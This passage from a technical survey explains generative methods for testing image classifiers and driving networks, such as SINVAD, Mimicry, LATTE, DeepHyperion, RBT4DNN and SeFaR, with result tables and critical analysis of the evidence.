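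Pure static would also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore also added the two ratings together. Static would get a total of 2, while a clear digit and an evenly balanced one would both get about 6. The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer.

| | Unaltered seeds | CW | FGSM | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sum of ratings | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
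| MNIST, seconds per image | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
| EMNIST, sum of ratings | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| EMNIST, seconds per image | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

The sums show that SINVAD's images still looked like digits or letters. The times are weak evidence, since they differed very little from FGSM's, and the difference was statistically significant only on MNIST.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the latent space matches human perception better than pixel space does. The ratings support this, but they also make it harder to use the images as failing tests. If people cannot decide whether an image shows a 7 or a 9, the classifier's answer of "9" is hardly an error. SINVAD searches for the point where the classifier's prediction changes, and the better the latent space matches perception, the closer that point will be to where people's answers change too.

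SINVAD can also warn of bad training data, a use that does not need each image to have a clear label. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some training labels for pairs of digits such as 0 and 1, then counted how often the search could turn one digit of the pair into an image that the network classified as the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, this success rate tracked the share of wrong labels more closely than the error rate on ordinary test images did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.53 respectively.

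Results also depend on the VAE, because encoding and decoding an image can damage it even if nothing is changed in between. VAEs with very small latent spaces rebuilt one unusual "7" as a 3, a 4 or a 9. On ten classes of small ImageNet pictures, a classifier was 67.4% accurate on the originals, 59.5% on versions rebuilt by an advanced VAE and 32.6% on those rebuilt by a simple one. A tester who doesn't check the classifier on unchanged rebuilt images may blame it for the decoder's mistakes.

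### Feature Perturbations: a gradient attack in other coordinates

SINVAD's boundary search needs only the classifier's outputs, but it has to find useful changes by trial and error. A tester with white-box access can compute them instead. Feature Perturbations, the generator by Dunn and colleagues, computes the numbers p that it adds inside BigGAN, a large conditional GAN trained on ImageNet photographs. Early layers of such a model tend to control the objects in the picture, while later ones control materials, edges and colours, so Dunn and colleagues adjust only the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers.

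1. Choose a class, draw a random latent vector and generate the seed.
2. Set every entry of p to 0.
3. Run the GAN again with p added to the outputs of its early layers, and run the classifier on the new image.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong, and work backwards through the classifier and then the GAN to get the gradient of the loss with respect to p.
5. Change p a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
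6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the classifier gives the wrong answer with enough confidence.

For a targeted test, the loss is

L = (highest confidence in any non-target class) − (confidence in the target class) + c

where c is the required margin. If the target class has a confidence of 0.6, the next class has 0.3 and c is 0.2, then L is −0.1. The search stops as soon as L is negative.

Feature Perturbations is close to PGD apart from the coordinates it perturbs. It starts p at zero and stops at the first sufficiently confident error, instead of clipping p to a budget. In practice, this kept p small enough that Dunn and colleagues saw no need to penalize its size.

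The change of coordinates makes errors harder to reach for a given change in pixels. For the earlier three-pixel gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), FGSM with ε = 0.01 predicts a rise in the loss of 0.035. Now suppose that raising one latent value by 0.01 brightens the first two pixels by 0.01 and darkens the third by 0.01. The predicted rise is then

0.01 × (2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 0.5 × (−1)) = 0.005

or a seventh as much. The latent search cannot darken the second pixel without darkening the first as well, because the GAN ties them together. It usually has to change the image much more to cause an error, but the change is of a kind that occurs in real photographs, such as a shift in an object's position.

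Larger changes risk changing the label. 80% of tests keep their label, and Dunn and colleagues say that a stricter limit on p would increase this share but require more computation per test.

### Mimicry and CIT4DNN

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, which separates kinds of change more explicitly. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector with a separate part for each layer. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts mainly control shape and perspective, the next four textures and finer structure, and the rest colour.

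Mimicry generates a seed image and then a second image from the class that the classifier ranks second for the seed. It blends the two images' intermediate vectors with a separate weight for each layer, so it can give a car some of a truck's shape without changing its colour. Using only the classifier's outputs, an evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier assigns equal confidence to both classes.

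Weißl and colleagues asked people to select every class they recognised in each image. They used ten images per tool and had about 20 usable participants per dataset. The table shows the share of answers that included any of the classes, followed by the share that included the seed's class.

| Dataset | Mimicry, any class | Mimicry, seed's class | SINVAD, any class | SINVAD, seed's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
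| MNIST | 96.5% | 46.0% | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 41.7% | 75.7% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71.1% | 18.8% | 70.7% | 24.3% |

People found Mimicry's images easier to recognise on every dataset, though only barely on ImageNet. But fewer than half of the answers named the seed's class on any dataset, as one would expect from a tool that aims for the midpoint between two classes. On complex images, SINVAD mostly blurred the seed, so people could often still make out the original object, which explains its slight advantage on ImageNet. Mimicry was also much slower, taking about 79 seconds for 15,000 classifier queries on MNIST, compared with 3 seconds for SINVAD.

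CIT4DNN aims instead to cover the latent space systematically, including its rare regions. It divides each latent coordinate of a VAE into ranges and generates tests that together contain every combination of ranges for any small group of coordinates. Software testers call this combinatorial testing. Three coordinates with four ranges each have 64 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every combination for any two coordinates. CIT4DNN finds failures by differential testing.

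### LATTE: part of the way to another class

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a newer black-box tool. LATTE generates each test without a search, by taking a single step from a seed towards an example of another class, called an anchor.

LATTE uses a vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE. This model has a codebook, a fixed list of latent vectors learned in training, and its decoder accepts only vectors from that list. LATTE's codebook has 512 entries. The procedure is as follows:

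1. Encode the seed.
2. Pick another class at random, pick an image from that class as the anchor, and encode it.
3. Move from the seed's latent vector towards the anchor's by a fixed fraction of the distance.
4. Quantise the result, which means replacing it with the nearest codebook entry.
5. Decode it into an image and run the classifier.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new anchors.

The formula for step 3 appears in a paper on LATTE's predecessor, *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* by Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025):

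z_new = (1 − λ) · z_seed + λ · z_anchor

LATTE divides the line between seed and anchor into ten equal parts, and its setting E is how many of those parts to move along the line. The default, E = 3, corresponds to λ = 0.3, and the highest setting tested, E = 5, corresponds to λ = 0.5.

Quantising keeps the decoder's inputs similar to those it saw in training, but it also changes the length of the step. Suppose the seed is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (10, 0), and the codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 1) and (10, 0). With a step of E = 1, the new point is (1, 0), which quantising returns to the seed. With E = 3, the new point is (3, 0), which quantising moves to (4, 1), about 4.1 from the seed instead of the 3 the tester requested.

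Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry on 100 seeds that the networks had classified correctly. The table gives the number of failures and, in brackets, the time in seconds, averaged over ten runs. The times exclude training the generative models.

| Dataset | Network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 322 (11.8) | 2,451 (38.3) | 2,982 (8.7) |
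| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 298 (11.4) | 2,314 (39.4) | 2,875 (8.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 684 (13.5) | 4,287 (41.8) | 5,513 (9.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 612 (13.1) | 4,062 (39.2) | 4,802 (9.1) |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 942 (68.4) | 5,614 (214.3) | 6,137 (53.7) |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 815 (72.3) | 5,429 (198.4) | 6,284 (51.3) |

LATTE found 9% to 29% more failures than Mimicry, in roughly a quarter of the time. It is fast because its tests don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics processor can decode them in large batches. LATTE found at least one failure from every seed, while Mimicry did so for 98% or 99% of seeds and SINVAD for 29% to 44%.

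In a separate comparison based on disagreement between two networks, LATTE also found about twice as many failures as CIT4DNN among 10,000 tests (4,726 against 2,696 on Fashion-MNIST, and 4,991 against 2,463 on SVHN).

### How many of LATTE's failures are errors?

In the comparison with SINVAD and Mimicry, a test counts as a failure whenever the network's prediction differs from its prediction for the seed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is not necessarily an error. Each step moves the test towards another class, and at E = 5 it is halfway there, so the new prediction may be correct. This could happen often, judging by the low label-preservation figures for Mimicry, which also blends two classes.

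Duan and colleagues limited E to 5 because tests beyond that point looked more and more like the anchor. Raising E from 1 to 5 produced more failures, though the increase began to level off at E = 3 or 4. Some of the increase probably comes from tests whose correct label changed. Measuring how much would require human labels for a sample of tests at each setting, which the paper doesn't report.

It instead measures semantic drift, using a separate vision network, DINOv2, to turn the seed and the test into lists of features. The drift is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so identical images have a drift of 0. The table shows the averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

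| Dataset | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.135 ± 0.056 | 0.159 ± 0.067 | 0.112 ± 0.052 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.124 ± 0.055 | 0.142 ± 0.060 | 0.103 ± 0.053 |
| ImageNet | 0.093 ± 0.048 | 0.114 ± 0.051 | 0.066 ± 0.046 |

LATTE's tests drift least from their seeds on average, so greater drift doesn't explain its higher failure counts. But the differences between tools are smaller than the spread within each tool, and a test with low drift can still have a different label from its seed, as can one with a small pixel change. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, drift rose to about 0.29 at E = 5.

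The paper also gives the test budget inconsistently, as 10,000 tests per seed in some places and 10,000 in total in others. With 100 seeds, the per-seed budget would mean a million tests, and LATTE's 2,982 failures on LeNet-4 would be 0.3% of its tests instead of 30%. The times fit the smaller budget better, since the paper describes them as the time for 10,000 tests. The failure counts for LeNet-5 at the default setting also differ, with 2,875 in the table and more than 4,300 in the text on the choice of E.

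Finally, the three tools use different generative models and pursue different goals. Mimicry uses many queries to refine each image until two classes are evenly balanced, so counting changed predictions doesn't measure how well it does what it was built to do. The comparison is good evidence that LATTE changes predictions quickly, but much weaker evidence that stepping towards anchors is the best way to find errors.

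### Choosing the generative model

Maryam and colleagues isolated the effect of the generative model by running the same search, a genetic algorithm with 25 latent vectors, on all three kinds of model. The algorithm scores each vector by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus the classifier's highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means an error. In each round, it keeps the best vectors and replaces the others with randomly altered combinations of the ones it kept. If the score stops improving, it doubles the size of the random changes. It also keeps every coordinate within the range seen during the model's training, which preliminary experiments had shown to be essential for valid images.

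They generated 100 seeds for each model on each of five tasks and searched for up to 250 rounds, starting only from seeds that the classifier got right. A total of 364 participants then labelled the failing images, with two people labelling each one. An image counted as valid only if both assigned it to a class.

The table gives the results for the larger of two starting step sizes. Each cell shows the number of failures, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept the seed's label.

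| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Nearly every search ended in a failure, so the number of failures mostly reflects how many usable seeds each model produced. Only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears were good enough for the classifier to recognise. The last figure in each cell is more useful to a tester. By that measure, the GAN did best on the two digit datasets, and the diffusion model did best on colour photographs. (The paper's text puts its lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times, but 37 against 5 is about seven times.)

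The diffusion model probably succeeded partly because its text prompt specifies the class throughout the search, which keeps pulling the image back towards that class. The model had also already been trained extensively on other images, and Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for teddy bears and pizzas. The ImageNet results may therefore overstate how well it works.

Across all 15 combinations in the table, 363 of 1,104 failures (33%) were valid and kept their label. With a starting step one-tenth the size, 271 of 715 (38%) did. The larger step produced more useful tests, but also more bad ones for people to filter out. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce quality, and the overall drop is small. But on SVHN, the larger step reduced the number of useful tests from the diffusion model from 15 to 4.

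The diffusion model is also slow, taking about 1.9 seconds to generate an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN and 0.01 for the VAE. For the pizza task, the diffusion search needed about 13 rounds of 25 images to find each failure, or ten minutes of image generation. The GAN search needed about 48 rounds per failure, but these took only 25 seconds. Although a smaller share of the GAN's tests were useful, it still produced useful tests more than ten times as fast. But training that GAN took 15 days, while fine-tuning the diffusion model took half an hour.

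For simple greyscale images, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate than a VAE or a GAN. For photographs, the choice depends on whether computing time or human labelling is scarcer. A diffusion model takes a lot of computing time, but a larger share of the failures found with it will be worth having a person check.

### Keeping the images typical

A tester can also improve the images without changing the model, by keeping the search near the middle of the latent space, where the training images were most common. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, by Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), examines a standard way to do this in StyleGAN, called truncation. It moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

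w_new = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, a coordinate of 5 whose average is 1 becomes 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. Lower values of ψ give more typical images but less variety.

Merabishvili and colleagues generated tests in the style of Mimicry, blending each seed with a rival class and looking for the smallest blend that changed the prediction. They collected 25 failing images per setting. Two annotators saw each image with the name of its seed's class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class. The variety figures are average differences between the images the annotators accepted, measured with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look.

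| ψ | MNIST, accepted | MNIST, variety | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 16 of 25 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of accepted tests on MNIST, but variety fell by about a fifth. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. On Fashion-MNIST, the annotators accepted at least 23 of 25 images at every setting, which left little room for improvement. Each figure is based on 25 images and two annotators, so the apparent peak at 0.6 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that some truncation helps on MNIST is more convincing.

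On CIFAR-10, truncation at ψ = 0.5 also reduced the number of seeds the tester had to try for each accepted test from about 21 to about 7.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried generating tests by truncation without blending in a second class. This method lowers ψ in steps until the prediction changes. On Fashion-MNIST it needed 93 seeds to produce 25 accepted tests, while blending at a fixed ψ needed between 392 and 718 for about the same number. On MNIST it did no better than blending at ψ = 0.6.

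The failures this method finds can be unusually persuasive. In one MNIST example, the classifier gave the intended label to an image that people could not accept as that digit. At ψ = 0.55, the image had become an acceptable example of the digit, but the classifier got it wrong. A change in the image's true label cannot explain this failure, because the image had become more like the intended digit.

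Truncation limits how unusual an image can be, but it doesn't let the tester choose which feature changes. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) says that the random latent changes Maryam and colleagues use also give limited fine-grained control over the tests. A tester who wants the same pizza in dimmer light has to generate many variations and look for one that fits.

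## Generating tests from named features and written requirements

Testers can control what a generator changes by first choosing which features may vary, such as the slant of a digit or the colour of a car, and then building the generator around that choice. The strictest generators can redraw a digit only by bending its strokes. With the most open ones, a tester writes a sentence describing the change and an image-editing model makes it.

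### Drawing digits as curves

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a test generator that edits curves rather than pixels. A tracing program converts an MNIST image into Bézier curves, smooth segments defined by a start point, an end point and control points that bend the line between them. DeepJanus moves one of these points slightly and converts the drawing back into a 28-by-28-pixel image. The result still consists of pen-like strokes, but they may no longer form the original digit.

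Testers call this model-based generation because the tool edits a model of the input (here, the curves) and then generates the input from it. DeepJanus does the same with roads in a driving simulator. It represents each road as a smooth curve through a sequence of points, moves the points, and rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square.

DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network gets right and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella call these pairs the frontier of behaviours. An evolutionary search starts from two near-copies of a seed and scores each image by its margin, which is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The margin is negative when the network is wrong. Maryam and colleagues used the same score.

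The search tries to lower the product of the two margins. Margins of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30, while 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.06. If only one margin is negative, the pair has reached the frontier and gets the best possible score, −1. If both are negative, the product is positive again, which discourages the search from going far past the frontier. Another score rewards pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the pairs already found.

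Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two digit classifiers of the same design, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. They then showed people pairs of misclassified digits, one from each classifier, and asked which was easier to read. In 77 of 100 comparisons, both judges chose the weaker classifier's digit, and in only 4 did both choose the better classifier's. The better classifier therefore tends to fail on digits that people also find harder to read, although people still read 69 of its 90 sampled failures as the intended digit.

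The frontier was also farther from a cleanly typeset digit for the better classifier, at an average distance of 10.60 compared with 10.33 for the weaker one. The difference is small but statistically significant over ten runs. The distances from the pixel-based tool DLFuzz, 9.89 and 9.98, did not distinguish the two classifiers.

### Filling a map of features

A frontier pair shows that the network fails on a particular image, but not which features tend to cause failures. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same curves to fill a map whose axes are features the tester has chosen.

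To choose the axes, three of the researchers looked at MNIST digits and agreed on four features. They then rated 630 images and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of bright pixels matched the boldness ratings with a correlation of 0.67. The total distance between consecutive sections of the drawing matched discontinuity better (0.90), and the slope of a line fitted through the digit matched rotation less well (0.43). They dropped smoothness because people often disagreed about it and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05.

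With two features as axes, the map is a grid in which each cell stands for a combination such as "thin and leaning left". DeepHyperion fills it as follows:

1. Measure the features of the seeds and put each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the one with the lowest margin.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and move a curve point in its image.
3. Measure the new image's features to find its cell.
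4. Keep the new image if that cell is empty or if its margin is lower than that of the image already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

Because step 2 ignores how well each cell is doing, the search spreads over the map instead of gathering around the network's weakest point.

Starting from 900 handwritten fives, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 failures in an hour on the map of rotation and boldness, and 1,163 and 2,658 on two other maps. DLFuzz found 111 and DeepJanus found 43. DeepJanus discards pairs that resemble ones it already has, which probably explains part of its low count. But DeepHyperion's failures also filled more cells of every map than DLFuzz's or DeepJanus's.

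The map also gives the share of generated images in each cell that the classifier got wrong. For example, it was very likely to misclassify thin fives that lean left. It also often misclassified bold fives in which part of the stroke closed into a circle, but Zohdinasab and colleagues remark that such a digit could pass for a 6 or a 9. A high failure rate may therefore mean that the classifier is weak in that region or that the images there no longer look like fives, and the tester has to look at them to find out which.

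They also mapped a simulated self-driving car, using features of the road and of the car's behaviour. No combination of the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest turn was reliably dangerous. Clear danger regions appeared when the car's average position in its lane was plotted against either the variation in its steering or the sharpness of the tightest turn. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the experiment counts leaving the lane as a failure, and a car that drives near the edge is already close to failing.

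Both tools need a model of the input that a program can edit, such as a short list of curves that describes an image. Nobody has such a list for a photograph of a goldfinch, for example. DeepHyperion also needs a formula for every feature.

### Gradient steps on named parameters

In 2019, researchers applied gradient attacks to named features of photographs and 3D scenes. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee et al., 2019) used generative models that edit a face according to a list of numbers, one for each attribute, such as eyeglasses or age. Like Feature Perturbations, the attack follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generative model, but it changes only these numbers.

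The target model classified faces as male or female and was 99.7% accurate on unaltered photographs. The table shows its accuracy on 500 faces after the gradient attack, and after an attack that tried ten random settings and kept the one with the highest loss. The two kinds of face editor are Fader Networks and AttGAN.

| Editor and attributes | Accuracy, gradient attack | Accuracy, random settings |
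|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network, age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes at once (three versions) | 1.0–3.0% | 81.0–89.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, the gradient attack found far more errors than random settings did, and using more attributes made the attack stronger. With AttGAN and five attributes, ten random guesses did much better than the gradient attack, which suggests that the gradient search was working badly there.

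Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Both AttGAN sets included a moustache, which is relevant to whether a face looks male. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, so editing the nose may alter other parts of the face.

They also compared their attack with pixel attacks limited to ε = 1.74 in L∞, the largest pixel change their best attack had made. The classifier's accuracy was 91.6% under FGSM, 26.2% under PGD and 0% under CW. A limit of 1.74 allows any change on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and covers most of the range on a scale from −1 to 1. A well-tuned PGD attack should therefore have reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the 26.2% result is weak evidence that changing attributes works better than changing pixels.

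*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) replaces the face editor with a renderer, a program that draws an image from a description of a scene. The description, θ, lists properties such as an object's position and colour and the camera angle. The renderer, R, is differentiable, which means that we can calculate how each pixel would change if a property changed slightly.

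They give a simple recipe for converting any pixel attack. Wherever the attack adds a perturbation to the image, add it to θ instead, and use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the renderer. A step of I-FGSM, before any clipping, becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · sign(∇L(R(θₜ), y))

where the gradient is now with respect to θ. One difficulty is that the entries of θ have different units. A step of 0.1 could mean a rotation of about 6 degrees for one entry and a slight change of colour for another. Jain and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any single measure of distance suits such a mixture.

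Their main test used VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and computer models of objects in 12 classes. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 52.9% under the converted I-FGSM and to 48.5% under the converted CW attack. The classifier misclassified every bus under both attacks but still recognised more than 80% of aeroplanes.

Random rotations of up to 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees) in either direction reduced accuracy to 58.2%, and a sampling method that spreads the rotations more evenly reduced it more than any of the gradient attacks did. On another classifier, ResNet-50, the converted I-FGSM reduced accuracy the most. Gradients help less here than in pixel space because random sampling can cover a handful of parameters fairly well, but not 150,000 pixel values.

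### Turning a written requirement into tests

All of these methods start from a seed and assume that its label still applies after the change. Engineers who test aircraft or medical devices often start from written requirements instead. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, apply this approach to neural networks, using requirements of the form "if [precondition], then the network shall [postcondition]". One example for a driving network is:

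If a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate.

In symbols, the requirement for every image x is

φx(x) ⇒ φy(N(x))

Here N(x) is the network's output, φx is the precondition and φy is the postcondition. The statement means that if the precondition is true of the image, then the postcondition is true of the network's output. It is false only when the precondition holds and the postcondition doesn't, so an image with no vehicle ahead cannot violate the example requirement, whatever the network outputs.

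This gives the tester an oracle without a seed, though an incomplete one. The example requirement comes from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues made the precondition narrower than the law, since 10 metres is too close at any speed the rule covers. They made the postcondition looser, since it forbids acceleration but does not require braking. Any behaviour that violates the requirement therefore also violates the law, but a network can meet the requirement and still drive badly.

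The remaining problem is to produce images that satisfy the precondition. Their tool, RBT4DNN, does so in five steps:

1. Label each training image with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane".
2. Select the images whose labels satisfy the precondition.
3. Fine-tune Flux, a diffusion model that generates images from text, on the selected images, with the precondition as their caption.
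4. Prompt the tuned model with the precondition to generate test images.
5. Run the network on each test and check the postcondition. "Shall not accelerate", for example, means that the acceleration it outputs must be zero or less.

The labels for step 1 can come from measurements of a digit's shape, from a graph of the lanes and vehicles in a scene, or from a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Step 3 is necessary because Flux alone produced driving scenes in which the camera height varied and cars faced the wrong way. This step trains only a small set of added weights, which took an average of 52 to 83 minutes per model.

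Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for digits, faces, driving scenes and animals. For the 19 requirements that did not concern animals, 91.9% of the generated images met the precondition, as measured by classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms. The figure for driving scenes alone was 82.3%. Images from an older tool based on DeepHyperion and from a set of simple image changes rarely met the preconditions, but neither method was designed to meet them.

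The generated tests included failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. For each of the ten cases with the most failures, the researchers inspected 30 failing images, and they put the false-positive rate below 11.5%. That rate is a share of all the tests, but a developer is more likely to care about the share of failures that are false alarms. One requirement said that the car shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. About 11.3% of its tests failed, and the reported false-positive rate is also 11.3%, because all 30 of the inspected failures showed a vehicle too close ahead and were therefore false alarms.

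The researchers traced this to training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, which had apparently made the model worse at distinguishing distances. After they removed those images and retrained the model, one test in 1,000 failed, again because of a false alarm.

A failure can also point to a badly written requirement. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failing images the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance limit, such as "within 25 metres", to the precondition.

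One of the four animal requirements was that anything with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get one of the 59 bird labels in ImageNet. Across all four, three strong classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. When all three failed on an insect, they often labeled the image as a flower instead, for example when a moth was sitting on a daisy. Such an image contains both, so the developer has to decide whether "daisy" is a mistake.

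### Changing features that should not matter

RBT4DNN tests whether a network meets a requirement on new images, but it does not identify which part of the scene caused a failure. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with images on which the network meets the requirement and changes one feature at a time, choosing features irrelevant to the requirement. If the network then breaks the requirement, the changed feature is the likely cause.

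They call the property under test semantic-feature robustness. Let Δ(x, f) be image x after an edit to feature f. In its simplest form, the property is

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f))

for every image and every feature in a chosen set. This is too strict for a driving network, because braking very slightly harder after an edit would count as a violation. The tool, SeFaR, therefore tests a longer condition:

(φx(x) ⇒ φy(N(x))) ⇒ (φx(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ φy(N(Δ(x, f))))

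If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. The feature f can be any feature irrelevant to the precondition.

Experts write down the features as trees, which run from general to specific. Part of the description for driving scenes reads:

- VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
- Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
- Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

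"Or" allows any combination of the listed items, and "xor" allows at most one, since a vehicle can't be both a truck and a bus. The underscore stands for any unlisted features. A tester can also combine branches to ask for a green truck.

SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. Choose features from the trees, starting with the most general.
2. Give each seed image to an image-editing model, with a prompt that describes the change and tells the model to leave everything else alone.
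3. Run the network on the edited image and record a failure if its output violates the postcondition.
4. Show each failing image and its seed to a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, and ask it to list the differences.
5. Group descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and use the largest groups as names for what the failures have in common.
6. Start the next round with these more specific features, and drop those that caused no failures.

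Step 3 checks only the postcondition. SeFaR assumes that the edit has preserved the precondition, which its developers measured separately.

### Why the car accelerated

The main example uses the requirement that a car shall not accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead in its lane. The network complied on the original images. In the first round, SeFaR replaced the vehicle ahead, and some of the new images made the network accelerate. The vision-language model compared the colour and type of vehicle in these images with the originals, so the next round changed only the colour in some images and only the type in others. Both changes caused failures. The analysis picked out trucks among the types, and green, blue and teal among the colours. Teal was not in the experts' tree.

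Mozumder and colleagues started with 100 seed images for each requirement and made 10 edits per seed for each feature, which gives 1,000 tests per feature. They tested the driving network on simulated scenes and an object detector on pictures from an experimental NASA rover. They also tested a network that finds big rocks in photographs of Mars. The table shows some of the results.

| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests that failed |
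|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate with a vehicle close ahead | Vehicle colour: green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle colour: blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle type: truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane, outside an intersection | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
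| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Changing two features at once often caused more failures than changing either alone, as with lighting and the traffic-light pole. But a green truck was less of a problem than a green vehicle in general.

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. That average excludes combinations of requirement and general feature that caused no failures, such as background changes in the example with a vehicle close ahead. A tester who tried features at random should therefore expect a lower failure rate. The 1,000 tests for a feature also come from only 100 scenes, so a few unusual scenes could account for many of the failures.

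The failure rates don't measure how badly the network behaved, either. If the postcondition's threshold is exactly zero, as it is in RBT4DNN, then the slightest acceleration counts as much as full acceleration.

### Did the named feature cause the failure?

An image editor may change more than the prompt asks for. According to classifiers and a question-answering model, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition, with averages of 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars. About one driving edit in eleven may therefore have broken the precondition, which is far too few to explain the 39.7% failure rate for green vehicles. The failure rates for blue vehicles and trucks are close to one in eleven, but broken edits could explain them only if nearly every such edit led to a failure.

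Background changes in the green-light example preserved the precondition least often, in 84.3% of images. Even if the other 15.7% had all failed because they didn't meet the precondition, 48 of the 63.7 percentage points would remain. The 19.2% failure rate for lighting is harder to interpret, because only 71.4% of images met the precondition for one equally specific feature, the density of trees. The developers inspected some of the rejected images and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict. They also mention that the green light is not always clearly visible in the seed image. The network shouldn't be expected to accelerate if the light isn't visible.

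The editor may also leave traces that were absent from the simulated images used to train the driving network. One could test for this by having the editor repaint the vehicle in its original colour and checking whether the network still meets the requirement. Changing the background in the scenes with a vehicle close ahead caused no failures, so the editor's traces alone are unlikely to explain the failures with green vehicles. This control is only partial, because the background edit may have left the vehicle itself untouched.

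The vision-language model can also miss a difference or describe one that isn't there. In addition, SeFaR's naming procedure uses only failing images. Suppose the editor paints 70% of all replacement vehicles blue, and 70% of the failing images show a blue vehicle. Blue would top the list even though it had no effect on the failure rate. The next round guards against this by deliberately changing vehicles to blue and measuring how often the network fails, so those failure rates are better evidence than the names alone.

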